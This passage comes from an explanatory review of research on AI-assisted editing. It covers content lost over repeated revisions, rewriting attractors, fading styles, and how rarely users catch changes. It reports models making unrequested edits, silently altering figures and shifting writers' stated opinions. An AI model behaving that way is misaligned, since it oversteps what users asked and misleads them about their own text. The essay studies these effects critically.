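By the end, the three best models had lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Most models could edit Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 or more after 20 interactions in only 11 of the 52 domains. Documents written in ordinary prose tended to degrade more than code and other highly structured files.

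A low score can mean that the model made unrequested changes or that it failed at the requested edit, for example by putting an expense in the wrong file. The score covers a whole round trip, so it can't separate the two. It measures how well a document's content survives editing, which is what matters to a user who assumes that everything is still there.

DELEGATE-52 is also harsher than most drafting loops. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes it as a stress test and notes that commercial products can add checks that reduce the damage. Scores also depend on document length. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) but 59.9 on documents ten times as long. These documents were lists such as calendars and playlists, so the figures may not carry over to prose.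 Still, they suggest that a one-page letter is at much less risk than a long report.

DELEGATE-52 also required every instruction to be exactly reversible, which excludes requests such as "improve the style". It is therefore strong evidence that models lose facts and structure over many edits, but it does not directly test whether they preserve a writer's tone.

Giving models editing tools didn't help in this test. With a basic set of tools for handling files and running code, GPT-5.4's final score was 68.3, slightly lower than without them. Tools for targeted edits could in principle protect the rest of a document, because the model would no longer have to reproduce all of it, but the models often used the tools to write out whole files again. A better-designed editor might do more to limit the damage.

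The problem seems worse with image editing. Laban and colleagues ran a small test of nine image models on six photographs, telling the models to change as little as possible beyond the request. After 20 interactions, the best model scored about 30. The scoring compares colours and pixels, so it isn't directly comparable with the scores for text, but explicitly telling the models to leave the rest alone was clearly not enough to prevent other changes.

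### Why a reviewer can miss the damage

The averages in the table fall smoothly, but individual documents declined in sudden drops. Many round trips left the content almost intact, and then a single one lowered the score by 10 to 30 points or more. These large drops account for over 80% of the total loss, even in the best models.

Someone who checks only some of the edits can easily miss errors that are concentrated in a few of them. Suppose all the damage in a session happens in one of ten round trips. A reviewer who checks two at random has a 20% chance of picking that one. If the same damage were spread evenly over all ten, either check could reveal it. Early checks may also be falsely reassuring. In 86% of runs, GPT-5.4 had no large drop in the first round trip, but by the tenth, more than half of the runs had included one.

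The kind of error also affects how easily a reviewer notices it. In the weakest models, around 70% of the loss came from missing content, and a document that has become much shorter is easy to notice. In the Claude 4.6 models, deletions explained only about a quarter of the loss, and most of the rest was content that was still there but wrong. To find a changed figure in a set of accounts, a reviewer has to know the right figure or look it up.

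Automated reviewers often missed such errors. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare each original with its reconstruction and rate how well the meaning had survived. When the two documents were of similar length, its ratings explained less than 25% of the variation in the domain-specific scores. Comparisons based on embeddings did worse. Both methods tended to rate damaged documents highly if they still looked like the original. People who know the subject might do better, but the study had no human reviewers.

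The researchers could also check the final document against the original, an advantage that ordinary users lack. A real series of edits is supposed to change the document, so a comparison with the first version would show the few changes nobody asked for mixed in with all the ones the user wanted.

### Results from newer models

Models have improved quickly on DELEGATE-52. The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 that Laban and colleagues tested came out 16 months apart, and the final score rose from 14.7 for the older model to 71.5 for the newer one. Nobody seems to have published results for models released since, which probably do better.

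The nearest substitute is *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026), a test that gave AI agents 210 editing tasks on Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. For each task, a program checks whether the agent made the requested changes and left specified other parts of the file intact. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex programming tool did best, passing 67.1% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 66.2% in the same tool.

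The pass rate doesn't isolate unrequested changes, because some of these failures were requested edits that went wrong. But Jiang and colleagues identify destructive editing as one of three main causes of failure. The agents turned structured objects into plain text, for example, or broke formulas and tables. The software around the model also mattered a lot. GPT-5.5 passed only 13.8% of the tasks when it had to use a fixed set of document commands instead of writing its own code.

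Checks like these depend on someone deciding in advance what must stay the same. *RevGuard* (2026) describes an editing system that makes this decision for every request. A language model turns the user's instruction into a contract that sets out what the edit may change and what it must preserve, and a second model reviews the contract. Software can then detect unrequested changes. But "make it warmer" is still ambiguous, and a model still has to decide whether the contract should protect the deadline.

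### Improvements that nobody requested

Some unrequested changes are improvements the user would welcome. If the tenant asks for a warmer letter and the model also corrects the spelling of the landlord's name, the tenant loses nothing. Human editors often do the same. This defense is weak for the DELEGATE-52 results, because a user who wants the original accounts back has no use for altered amounts. It is more plausible for the essays, where a clearer argument might please a student who asked only for help with grammar.

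Overall quality ratings don't show which changes were welcome. *RLDE* (2026) scores quality and restraint separately in a test of systems that correct writing. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored higher for overall quality than a system limited to a small set of editing operations (4.6 versus 4.4 out of 5), but its rate of unnecessary edits was also higher (22.1% versus 12.4%).

User satisfaction doesn't settle the matter either. In the trial on money and happiness, heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as people who had written without a model, even though they rated their own essays less creative and much less in their own voice. They may have thought the convenience was worth the loss, or they may not have cared much about an essay for a paid study.

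The direction of the changes is more informative. A model that improves essays by their writers' own standards should turn a sceptic's essay into a better sceptical essay. In a first draft, one student listed arguments for and against self-driving cars and ended by expressing wariness about them. When revising it, the student came out firmly against the cars and added points about lost jobs and inattentive passengers. GPT5-Mini's general revision of the same draft supported developing the technology and introducing it in stages.

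Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models' edits generally moved essays toward supporting self-driving cars, but their evidence consists of examples and embedding shifts, without a count of how many essays changed sides. If the pattern is real, it is hard to call it an improvement for writers who opposed self-driving cars. A common shift in style is easier to defend, since most writers would welcome fewer grammatical errors.

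In a better test, writers would list the claims and features of their draft that must survive before any revision began, since reading a polished revision may change what they want. They would then see each change next to the original wording, without knowing whether a model or a person had made it, and choose which version to keep. Unrequested changes would count as improvements if the writers kept them and as unwelcome if they rejected them. Writers would review the changes one at a time because someone who sees only the finished text could miss that an argument had been reversed and approve it.

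## Whether repeated revision pulls text toward the model's defaults

One revision that makes a letter slightly more polite than the tenant wanted does little harm, but 25 revisions might, depending on how the changes combine. Suppose each revision shifts the letter's politeness by one point. If the direction is random, the shifts mostly cancel, and the letter typically ends up about 5 points from where it started. If every shift goes the same way, it ends up 25 points away. Each revision might instead move the letter part of the way toward a particular level of politeness, so that the shifts shrink as the letter gets close.

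That level would be an attractor, a state toward which repeated rewriting moves texts from different starting points. If it matches what the model writes when nobody specifies a tone, repeated revision gradually replaces the user's choices with the model's defaults. (Errors in long document workflows add up too, but a wrong figure in a set of accounts doesn't bring it closer to any particular style.)

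### Estimating an attractor

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for attractors by passing 20 human-written texts from model to model. Each model in a chain received the previous model's output and the same instruction, either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. The researchers used six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and ran five 50-step chains for each combination of text, instruction and model. Software scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

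For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

x_final = I + s · x_initial.

The attractor x* is the score at which the two are equal, so x* = I / (1 − s). Substituting this into the first equation gives

x_final − x* = s (x_initial − x*).

The slope s is therefore the share of the original distance from the attractor that remains at the end of the chain. Perez and colleagues define the attractor's strength as 1 − s. A strength of 0 means there is no pull, and a strength of 1 means the final score does not depend on the starting score.

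Three invented letters of complaint score 2, 5 and 8 for politeness on a scale from 0 to 10. After ten rewrites, they score 5.6, 6.5 and 7.4. Each gap of 3 points shrinks to 0.9, so s is 0.3. The intercept I is 5, because 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.6, and the attractor is 5 / (1 − 0.3), or about 7.1. The two blunter letters became more polite, and the most polite one became less polite.

The slope describes the whole chain of ten rewrites. If the rewrites were equally strong, each would remove about 11% of the remaining distance, because 0.887¹⁰ is about 0.3. A pull that is hard to see in one revision can therefore remove most of a letter's bluntness over ten.

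A low slope means that the starting score no longer matters, but the texts may still not have converged. In chains of Llama 3 models, for example, positivity scores ended up in two separate clusters. A straight line fitted to such data still gives a single attractor, possibly between the clusters, where few texts end up. Perez and colleagues checked their method by estimating attractors from the first ten steps and comparing them with the texts after 50, but they judged the match by eye.

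They found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. The pull was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell to almost zero, which most users would welcome. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them. Rephrasing, the task closest to revising a letter, largely preserved the texts' original spread of positivity. So the evidence for a strong pull comes mainly from tasks that give the model a lot of freedom.

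### Rewriting that goes round in circles

Even when a model keeps the meaning of a text, repeated rewriting may stop producing new wording. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in succession. The models soon began to alternate between two versions of each sentence. In a sentence about the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini changed "safeguard" to "protection" and then back.

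To measure this, the researchers compared each version Tᵢ with the one two rounds earlier. If d is the edit distance between two texts, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, the score is

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂),

and perfect alternation scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. With longer texts, asking GPT-4o-mini for varied grammar and syntax lowered its score only from 0.80 to 0.67. The cycle also survived when the researchers switched at random between four prompts or alternated between four models. Instructions to polish a text, which are common in real drafting, produced a score of 0.86.

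When the researchers changed 5% of each text between rounds, replacing words with synonyms lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. These edits were random, so they can't show what a writer with a purpose could do, but they suggest that light rewording has little effect on how the model revises the text.

Part of the cycling comes from the procedure. In each round, the researchers generated ten paraphrases and passed on the most probable one, which favours repetition. Passing on a random one weakened the cycle. The results still suggest that a tenant who asks for a fifth or sixth rewording will mostly see variations on drafts they have already read. They don't show that different people's texts come to resemble each other, because each sentence alternated between its own pair of versions.

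Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, found a similar pattern in computer code, where distinct structures are easy to count. They had models modify small programs in chains of 300 steps and accepted every valid change. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 50 differently worded requests, 87% of 150 chains produced fewer than 20 program structures. A conventional method that replaces random parts of a program produced about 143. The random method may also make larger changes at each step, so the comparison probably overstates the models' tendency to stay within a few structures.

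Wording mattered far more here than in the paraphrasing study. A request for "minor but meaningful modifications" led to an average of 6 structures, while a request for "exploratory modifications" led to 140. This is probably partly because all the paraphrasing prompts asked for the same meaning in different words, whereas some of the programming prompts invited larger changes. Results also varied by model, from as few as one structure in 300 steps for Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning. That comparison had only one chain for each pairing of model and prompt, but a range this wide makes it hard to argue that all models inevitably return to earlier versions.

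### Styles that fade during a conversation

A model may also drift away from an instruction that the user gave only at the start. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested this in April 2026 with DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. They used three versions of each model, one told to be sarcastic, one told to be cold and formal, and one left on its default style. They ran each version through the same 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns, on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. Another model rated the resulting 90,000 replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as inappropriateness and empathy.

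The table shows how far each style was from the same model's default at the same point in the conversation. The early figures cover the first 33 turns.

| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |

Sarcasm moved about 60% of the way back to the model's default in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, but only 4% in Gemini. Coldness moved 15 to 28% of the way back across the three models. The drift was larger in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health than in those about entertainment.

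The rating method may account for some of this. The judging model was guided by human-rated examples from the same style and the same stage of a conversation. If the late examples were milder, they could have caused some of the drift in the scores. But Gemini's sarcasm hardly changed under the same judge, so the examples can't explain the whole result. A more important limit is that a model had written the user's turns in advance, so the user never complained when the sarcasm faded. A tenant who asks for a blunt letter in the first message and then makes ten requests about other matters is in a similar position, although the study tested conversations, not revisions of one text.

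Drift of this kind seems to level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had three open models play customers of a shop or an airline, each with a goal to pursue. At every turn they measured D, the gap between the model's predictions for the next word and those of GPT-4.1 with the same goal. They then fitted the change in D from one turn to the next as

ΔD = a + bD,

which gives a resting point of −a/b. D stayed within a narrow band instead of growing without limit. (Random fluctuation around a constant average would also give a negative b, so the fit doesn't prove that anything pulls the model back.) Reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the resting point, in the case of Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6. The reminders reduced the drift without ending it, and in some cases it resumed afterwards.

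### Chains with a person inside

None of these chains included a person who could object to the revisions, so they show only how a text or style changes if the user does not intervene. A few experiments have included people, but mostly with an older model and with short stories instead of letters.

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged 25 positions in a grid and gave each the same story about a man called John who can't find his key. In each of 25 rounds, the person or model at each position chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. When GPT-4o held every position, the stories began as the most varied but grew less so, converging on themes such as dreams and outer space. When 254 people shared the grid equally with GPT-4o, the stories began less varied but became the most varied by the end.

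Mixing people with the model produced the variety, because people preserved parts of the story that GPT-4o would have dropped. The people weren't more inventive than the model. Grids with only people had the least varied stories on average, because people kept John and his key. People in the mixed grids also moved toward the model, since the stories there fell between those from the people-only and model-only grids in vocabulary and theme.

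How much people add to the diversity of stories written with AI also depends on which task they do. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied stories that each went through a plan, a first draft and two rounds of review and revision. GPT-4 Turbo did every task for some stories and people did every task for others. In the remaining cases, people did one kind of task and the model did the rest. The researchers measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt. It was 0.19 when the model did everything and 0.53 when people did. Final stories scored 0.40 when people did only the revising, 0.36 when they wrote only the plan and 0.28 when they wrote only the first draft. When people only reviewed drafts, the score was 0.21, not statistically different from the model working alone.

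Reviewing is the role most like asking a chatbot for changes, so this result seems to count against premise 2 as well as premise 3. However, the reviewers had no story of their own in mind. They commented on a stranger's draft to make it more creative in general, and a different person usually handled each stage. In the experiment where people told GPT-5 how to draw an animal, they had a definite target, and their instructions moved the drawings toward it. The review result is therefore better evidence about people who want a text to be generally good than about people who want something specific.

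In the same study, the diversity of the stories fell over the two rounds of AI revision, by 0.04 in chains that began with a human plan and by 0.076 in chains with a human first draft. These drops are consistent with a pull toward the model's defaults, but diversity fell by 0.11 in the all-human chains, so convergence during revision is not unique to AI. Human revisers sometimes brought a draft that had strayed from the prompt back to it. In the all-AI chains, diversity rose slightly, by 0.024. Those stories were already very similar in the first draft, so later revisions had little room to make them more alike.

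A person can also choose among versions without writing anything, but this counteracts a pull toward the model's defaults only if their choices go against it. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) showed 50 people sets of eight posters ranging from sparse to busy and asked which they liked most. People chose one of the two posters in the middle of the range 56% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Chen and Jiao made the posters by hand to control how much they varied, and moderate designs may just look better. Still, if a model's suggestions cluster around its default, a user who tends to like the middle option will reinforce that default.

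### How hard a user has to push

The three invented letters show what pushing back requires. Suppose the tenant wants a politeness of 2 and the letter is already there. The next rewrite removes 11% of the 5.1 points between the letter and the attractor, which raises the score to about 2.6. To keep the letter at 2, the tenant has to take out about 0.6 points of politeness after every rewrite. In general, if each rewrite removes a share k of the distance to the attractor, holding a text at a target g takes a push of

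u = k (g − x*)

per round. A tenant who wants a score of 8 has to add only 0.1 points each time, and one who is happy with 7.1 doesn't have to do anything. Control therefore costs the most effort for people whose aims are furthest from the model's default.

A push that is too weak still has some effect. If the tenant removes only 0.3 points per round, the letter drifts up and settles at about 4.5, where the push and the pull are equal. That is well above the tenant's aim but well below the attractor.

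Correcting the letter once, at the end, takes less work than correcting it after every rewrite. After ten uncorrected rewrites the letter reaches 5.6, and a single correction of 3.6 points restores it. Ten separate corrections would add up to 5.8 points, because the pull is strongest when the letter is furthest from the attractor. Li and colleagues found that revisions people made last added the most diversity, which is consistent with this. But the tenant can only make a late correction if they still remember how blunt the letter was supposed to be.

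These sums assume that the pull is equally strong in every round, but real models often make their largest changes early. In the tests by Javaji and colleagues, ideas changed most in the first few turns and only gradually after about the fifth. The sums also treat the attractor as fixed, although a user can move it by changing the instruction. For example, asking the model to keep the letter blunt may save the tenant from correcting every draft by hand. The tenant may have to repeat the request, since its effect could fade as the personas did.

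When a user asks only to "make it better," the model's defaults determine what counts as better, unless an earlier message makes the aim clear. A tenant who wants a blunt letter and one who wants a polite letter would send the same request. Javaji and colleagues found that models stayed close to their first answer when asked just to "refine" an idea, while a request for novelty took Claude Sonnet 4 much further away. In *The Mirror Loop* (2025), three small models received ten successive instructions to improve or correct their own output, and by the middle of the sequence they had almost stopped changing it.

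To push back, people also have to notice that the text has changed, and a rise from 2 to 2.6 is easy to overlook. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) compared people who read original texts with people who read versions produced by 100 rounds of AI rewriting. It concluded that readers may not detect the changes and may even prefer the rewritten versions.

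## How much users check and rewrite the model's drafts

According to premise 4, users check the text they accept. Reading leaves little trace, so researchers mostly count edits, but a low count is ambiguous. A tenant who sends the model's letter unchanged may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, or may have skimmed it.

Let p be the share of drafts that contain something the user would want to change, and c the share of those drafts in which the user notices the problem and fixes it. Leaving needless edits aside, the share of drafts that the user edits is

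e = p · c.

An edit rate of 23% could come from a careful user who edits every draft that needs work, if 23% of drafts do, or from a careless user who edits only a quarter of the drafts that need work, if 92% do. Telling the two apart takes separate evidence about what was wrong with the drafts.

### Editing a paragraph until it reflects an opinion

The figure of 23% comes from the largest study of the question, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In June and July 2025, 1,501 UK adults each responded to three political propositions. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced a paragraph from one of these three inputs. The writer had to edit it by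 hand until it reflected their opinion and could not ask the model for another version.

Writers edited 23% of the model's paragraphs, usually only slightly. The median edited paragraph scored 0.96 for similarity to the model's version, where 1 means identical. The researchers then asked the writers which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone. The writers preferred the AI paragraph, including any edits, in 63% of the 4,503 cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. Convenience can't explain this result, because the writers had already written their own paragraphs.

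The edit rate stayed below 30% whatever input the model received. This is surprising because a model given only a number, such as 80 out of 100 for agreement, had to make up the writer's reasons. Writers checking for their own reasons should have edited these paragraphs much more than rewordings of their own text. Perhaps they were content with any sensible argument for their side.

### What readers inferred about the writers

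A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 dimensions, which covered the text, the writer's opinions and personality, and guesses about the writer's background. The readers did not know AI was involved. Röttger and colleagues define distortion as the average difference between readers' ratings of writers based on the AI-assisted paragraphs and their ratings of the same writers based on the writers' own paragraphs. The main analysis left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since those writers would probably not have sent the AI version.

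AI assistance significantly distorted readers' impressions on every dimension. On 100-point scales, it made writers seem more confident (+7.8), more extreme in their political opinions (+4.5) and more optimistic (+9.6), but less angry (−3.7). Readers found the paragraphs clearer (+9.5) and much more informative (+23.4). They also thought the writers were richer and better educated.

The distortions were smaller when the model had more of the writer's own text to work from. The table shows the average distortion across the 20 dimensions that readers rated from 0 to 100.

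| What the model received | Average distortion |
|---|---|
| Agreement rating only | 10.5 |
| Bullet points | 10.2 |
| Full paragraph, to "improve" | 6.0 |
| Full paragraph, to "rewrite" | 4.8 |

The last two rows are closest to revising a letter. Giving the model a complete paragraph cut the distortion roughly in half, but the writers' edits did not remove the rest.

AI assistance also narrowed the spread of readers' impressions on 22 of the 29 dimensions. For example, the standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed among the least confident gained 18.3 points, while those whose paragraphs seemed among the most confident gained 2.6. Some of that difference could be chance, because a paragraph that happened to get harsh raters will tend to look better in any second version, but this doesn't explain why the overall spread shrank.

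Writers rated how acceptable they would find each of these effects on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, they gave 80.8 to seeming clearer and 35.0 to seeming more extreme. Many of the drafts therefore contained something the writer would have objected to in principle. But a shift of 4.5 points is small, and a writer looking at one paragraph may not have been able to see it.

### Warnings and less distorting drafts

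In late 2025, Röttger and colleagues tested whether warning 669 new writers about these distortions would change what they accepted. Before editing and again before choosing a version, some writers saw a pop-up warning that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme and less open to change. Others read that AI makes writing clearer and more relevant, saw both messages, or saw neither. No notice had a detectable effect on how often people edited or which paragraph they preferred.

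The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers accept the text. That is plausible for general ignorance, but the notice described a tendency without pointing to anything in the paragraph on the screen, so a writer could believe it and still not see which sentence overstated their view. Each group also had fewer than 200 writers, so the study could have missed a small effect.

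A third study, with 769 writers, changed the drafts instead, using a 113-word instruction that told the model to preserve the writer's stance. AI assistance made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without the instruction and 6.2 points more extreme with it, which was not a significant difference.

The other method had the model write ten candidate drafts and used software to choose among them. One prediction model, f, estimated where readers would place a draft on the proposition, from 0 for strong disagreement to 100 for strong agreement. A second, g, used the writer's bullet points to estimate where readers would place the writer's own paragraph. With 50 as the neutral point, the excess extremity of draft yₖ, given bullet points b, is

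δₖ = |f(yₖ) − 50| − |g(b) − 50|.

The software picked the draft with the lowest w · |δₖ|, where δₖ is how much more extreme the draft would seem than the writer's own paragraph. The weight w was 0.688 for drafts that were too extreme and 0.448 for drafts that were too mild, because more writers had objected to seeming extreme. Suppose a writer's own paragraph would come across at 65, and three drafts would come across at 80, 69 and 60. Then δₖ is 15, 4 and −5, and the weighted scores are about 10.3, 2.8 and 2.2. The software would choose the third draft, although the second is slightly closer to the writer's position.

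This cut the polarising effect by 54.6%, to 3.4 points, but writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The chosen drafts also did less to make writers seem confident, clear and knowledgeable, so writers more likely missed the clarity and confidence, which readers tend to perceive together with extremity, than the extremity itself.

The fall is also evidence that writers were reading the drafts. Their preferences shifted by ten percentage points when only the paragraphs changed, which would not have happened if they had accepted whatever the model gave them.

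### Effects on trust and persuasion

In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues tested whether the distortions affect what readers do. They gave 802 new readers 20 pence per paragraph and let them pass any amount of it to the writer. Readers believed the money would triple and the writer could then return some of it, so passing on more showed more trust. On average, readers passed on 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 2.49 pence for high-distortion paragraphs and 0.58 pence for low-distortion ones.

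Another 7,996 readers rated their agreement with propositions before and after reading a paragraph. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further toward the paragraph's position than human-written ones did. The difference was 2.87 points when distortion was high and was not detectable when distortion was low.

The researchers take this as a sign that distortion itself causes the extra trust and persuasion. However, they sorted pairs of paragraphs by how differently earlier readers had rated the two paragraphs in each pair, rather than assigning distortion at random. AI changed impressions most where the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the high-distortion pairs probably contained the poorest human paragraphs, which almost any competent rewrite would have improved. The experiments are good evidence that AI-assisted paragraphs are more trusted and more persuasive, but weaker evidence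 that distortion is the reason.

The advantage may also shrink when readers expect AI. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, a job site that in April 2023 introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. Afterwards, the association between how closely a letter matched the job description and the applicant's chance of hearing back from the employer fell by about half. It also weakened for letters written without the tool, which suggests that employers had begun to give less weight to well-tailored letters in general.

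### Editing when something depends on the result

Röttger and colleagues caution that people may check AI text more carefully when they have more at stake than a paragraph for a study. Jo and Raghavan's experiment with short stories showed that payment does change how people use a model's text. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tested editing directly by paying 297 people with a background in computer science to edit three abstracts each. Each person earned $15, plus another $15 if at least two of three reviewers approved a randomly chosen one of their abstracts.

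Participants edited either the abstracts of published papers or versions that GPT-4o had written from the papers' content. Some knew which kind they had. The table shows the average size of their edits in characters.

| Draft | Source not disclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 310 | 248 |
| GPT-4o | 245 | 211 |

When people didn't know whether a draft came from AI or a human, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI drafts than in the human ones. Those with doctorates, however, edited the AI drafts more. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers recognize the quirks of AI text, while others take its fluency as a sign of quality. People did edit less when they found a draft more readable. Telling them that a draft came from AI did not lead them to edit it more.

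The lighter editing seems to have done little harm to the results. Reviewers who weren't told whether AI or a person had written the original abstracts accepted 71% of the edited AI abstracts and 73% of the edited human ones, a difference well within chance. By the standard they were paid to meet, the editors were right to leave more of the AI text alone. But they were summarizing other people's research, so they had no intentions of their own that the draft could depart from.

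Queiroz Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analyzed keystrokes from 869 of these editing sessions. Among people with a master's degree or more, knowing that a draft came from AI reduced the share of edits that restructured sentences or larger passages by 16 percentage points and raised the share that replaced words and phrases by 19 points. The disclosure seems to have made their editing shallower. After editing, the AI abstracts still had better-structured sentences, while the human ones were still more coherent overall.

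Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a higher-stakes case, medicine, and knew which drafts needed changing. They showed 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-generated reply to edit and send. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, four of the drafts contained errors. All four needed changing, so any error that remained was one the physician had failed to notice or act on. Epocrates reports that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited and that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately deal with the errors, which means only 25% to 35% did. Medical Economics adds that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply with an error, although 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. They might have been more careful with real patients.

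Hospital clinicians often reject the model's text. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. They started from the AI draft in 58% of cases and kept more than a tenth of its text in 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports a 19.4% usage rate for AI-drafted replies at a New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. The AI there drafted a reply to every message, including many that nobody answered, so clinicians did not necessarily read and reject every unused draft.

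Clinicians kept much more of AI-drafted notes on patients' visits. In the 960 notes for which *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* had editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words, so people using the same tool can have very different habits of checking. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that when clinicians edit such notes, they often correct names, medication doses and details of tests.

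The high rejection rates are consistent with the missed errors because a clinician can discard a reply at a glance if it sounds wrong for the patient, but has to check each claim to find a false statement in one that sounds right. As models improve, people will probably reject fewer drafts, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be in text that looks fine.

### Whether people who iterate check more

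In all the experiments so far, people edited one draft and could not ask the model to revise it. In ordinary chats they can, and those who do also question the model more. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 multi-turn conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. Software recorded whether each conversation showed any of 11 behaviours that Anthropic regards as signs of skilled use. In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier answers to refine their work. Users in these conversations were 5.6 times as likely as those in the others to question Claude's reasoning, and four times as likely to point out missing context.

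The comparison can't show that iterating makes people more critical, so it supports premise 4 less than it seems to. Anthropic notes that the findings are correlational and that something else, such as task complexity, could lead to both behaviours. A difficult task gives people more reason both to ask for changes and to doubt the answer. Questioning the model can also lead to more iteration, as when a tenant asks why the letter no longer mentions the deadline and the model writes a new draft in response.

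Conversation length alone could produce much of the gap, because the software recorded only whether a behaviour occurred at all in a conversation. If every user message has a 5% chance of questioning the model, a conversation with two user messages has about a 10% chance of containing such a question, while one with twelve has a 46% chance. The longer conversation is nearly five times as likely to count as critical, even though each message is equally likely to question the model.

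In the same data, users iterated more but questioned the model less when a conversation produced an artifact, meaning an output such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. About 12% of the conversations did so. In these, users were 9.7 percentage points more likely to iterate, and also more likely to state their goal and specify a format. They were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question the reasoning (3.1).

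Anthropic suggests that users may question a polished result less because it looks finished. Some users may also have checked the work outside the conversation, by running the code or showing the document to a colleague. Others may have been working on things where appearance mattered more than factual accuracy. The data can't distinguish between these explanations but do show that a long series of requests is poor evidence of careful checking.

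### Feeling in control while accepting errors

People's sense of control is not a good guide either. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, April 2026), 48 people wrote a cover letter in about 20 minutes with an assistant that suggested the next sentence. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5, an old model, and the researchers deliberately added a spelling or grammar mistake to two of every five. Before starting, half the participants watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a longer one that also explained how it worked.

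People who got the explanation accepted more flawed suggestions per word, and their finished letters contained more errors, although the researchers had expected the explanation to make them more watchful. This may be because understanding the system made them trust it more. The finding is tentative because each group had 24 people and the analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory. The group that got the explanation also had fewer native English speakers (42% versus 67%), although native language did not significantly predict how many flawed suggestions people accepted.

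Both groups felt strongly in control, with no significant difference between them, even though one group let more errors through. In interviews, participants said they could decide when to ask for a suggestion, turn it down or delete it later. Everyone had these same veto powers, so the feeling of control seems to have depended on what the tool allowed people to do.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

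Checking a text is also harder when people no longer know which parts came from the model. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to suggest solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then write a sentence about each. They produced half of the ideas with a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini and half alone, and did the same for the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and had to say where the idea and the wording of each had come from.

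| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Correct about idea | Correct about sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When an idea had come from the chatbot but the person had written it up, people correctly identified the idea's source less than half the time. Most often they claimed the idea as their own. Their confidence in these answers averaged 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when they had done everything themselves, and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

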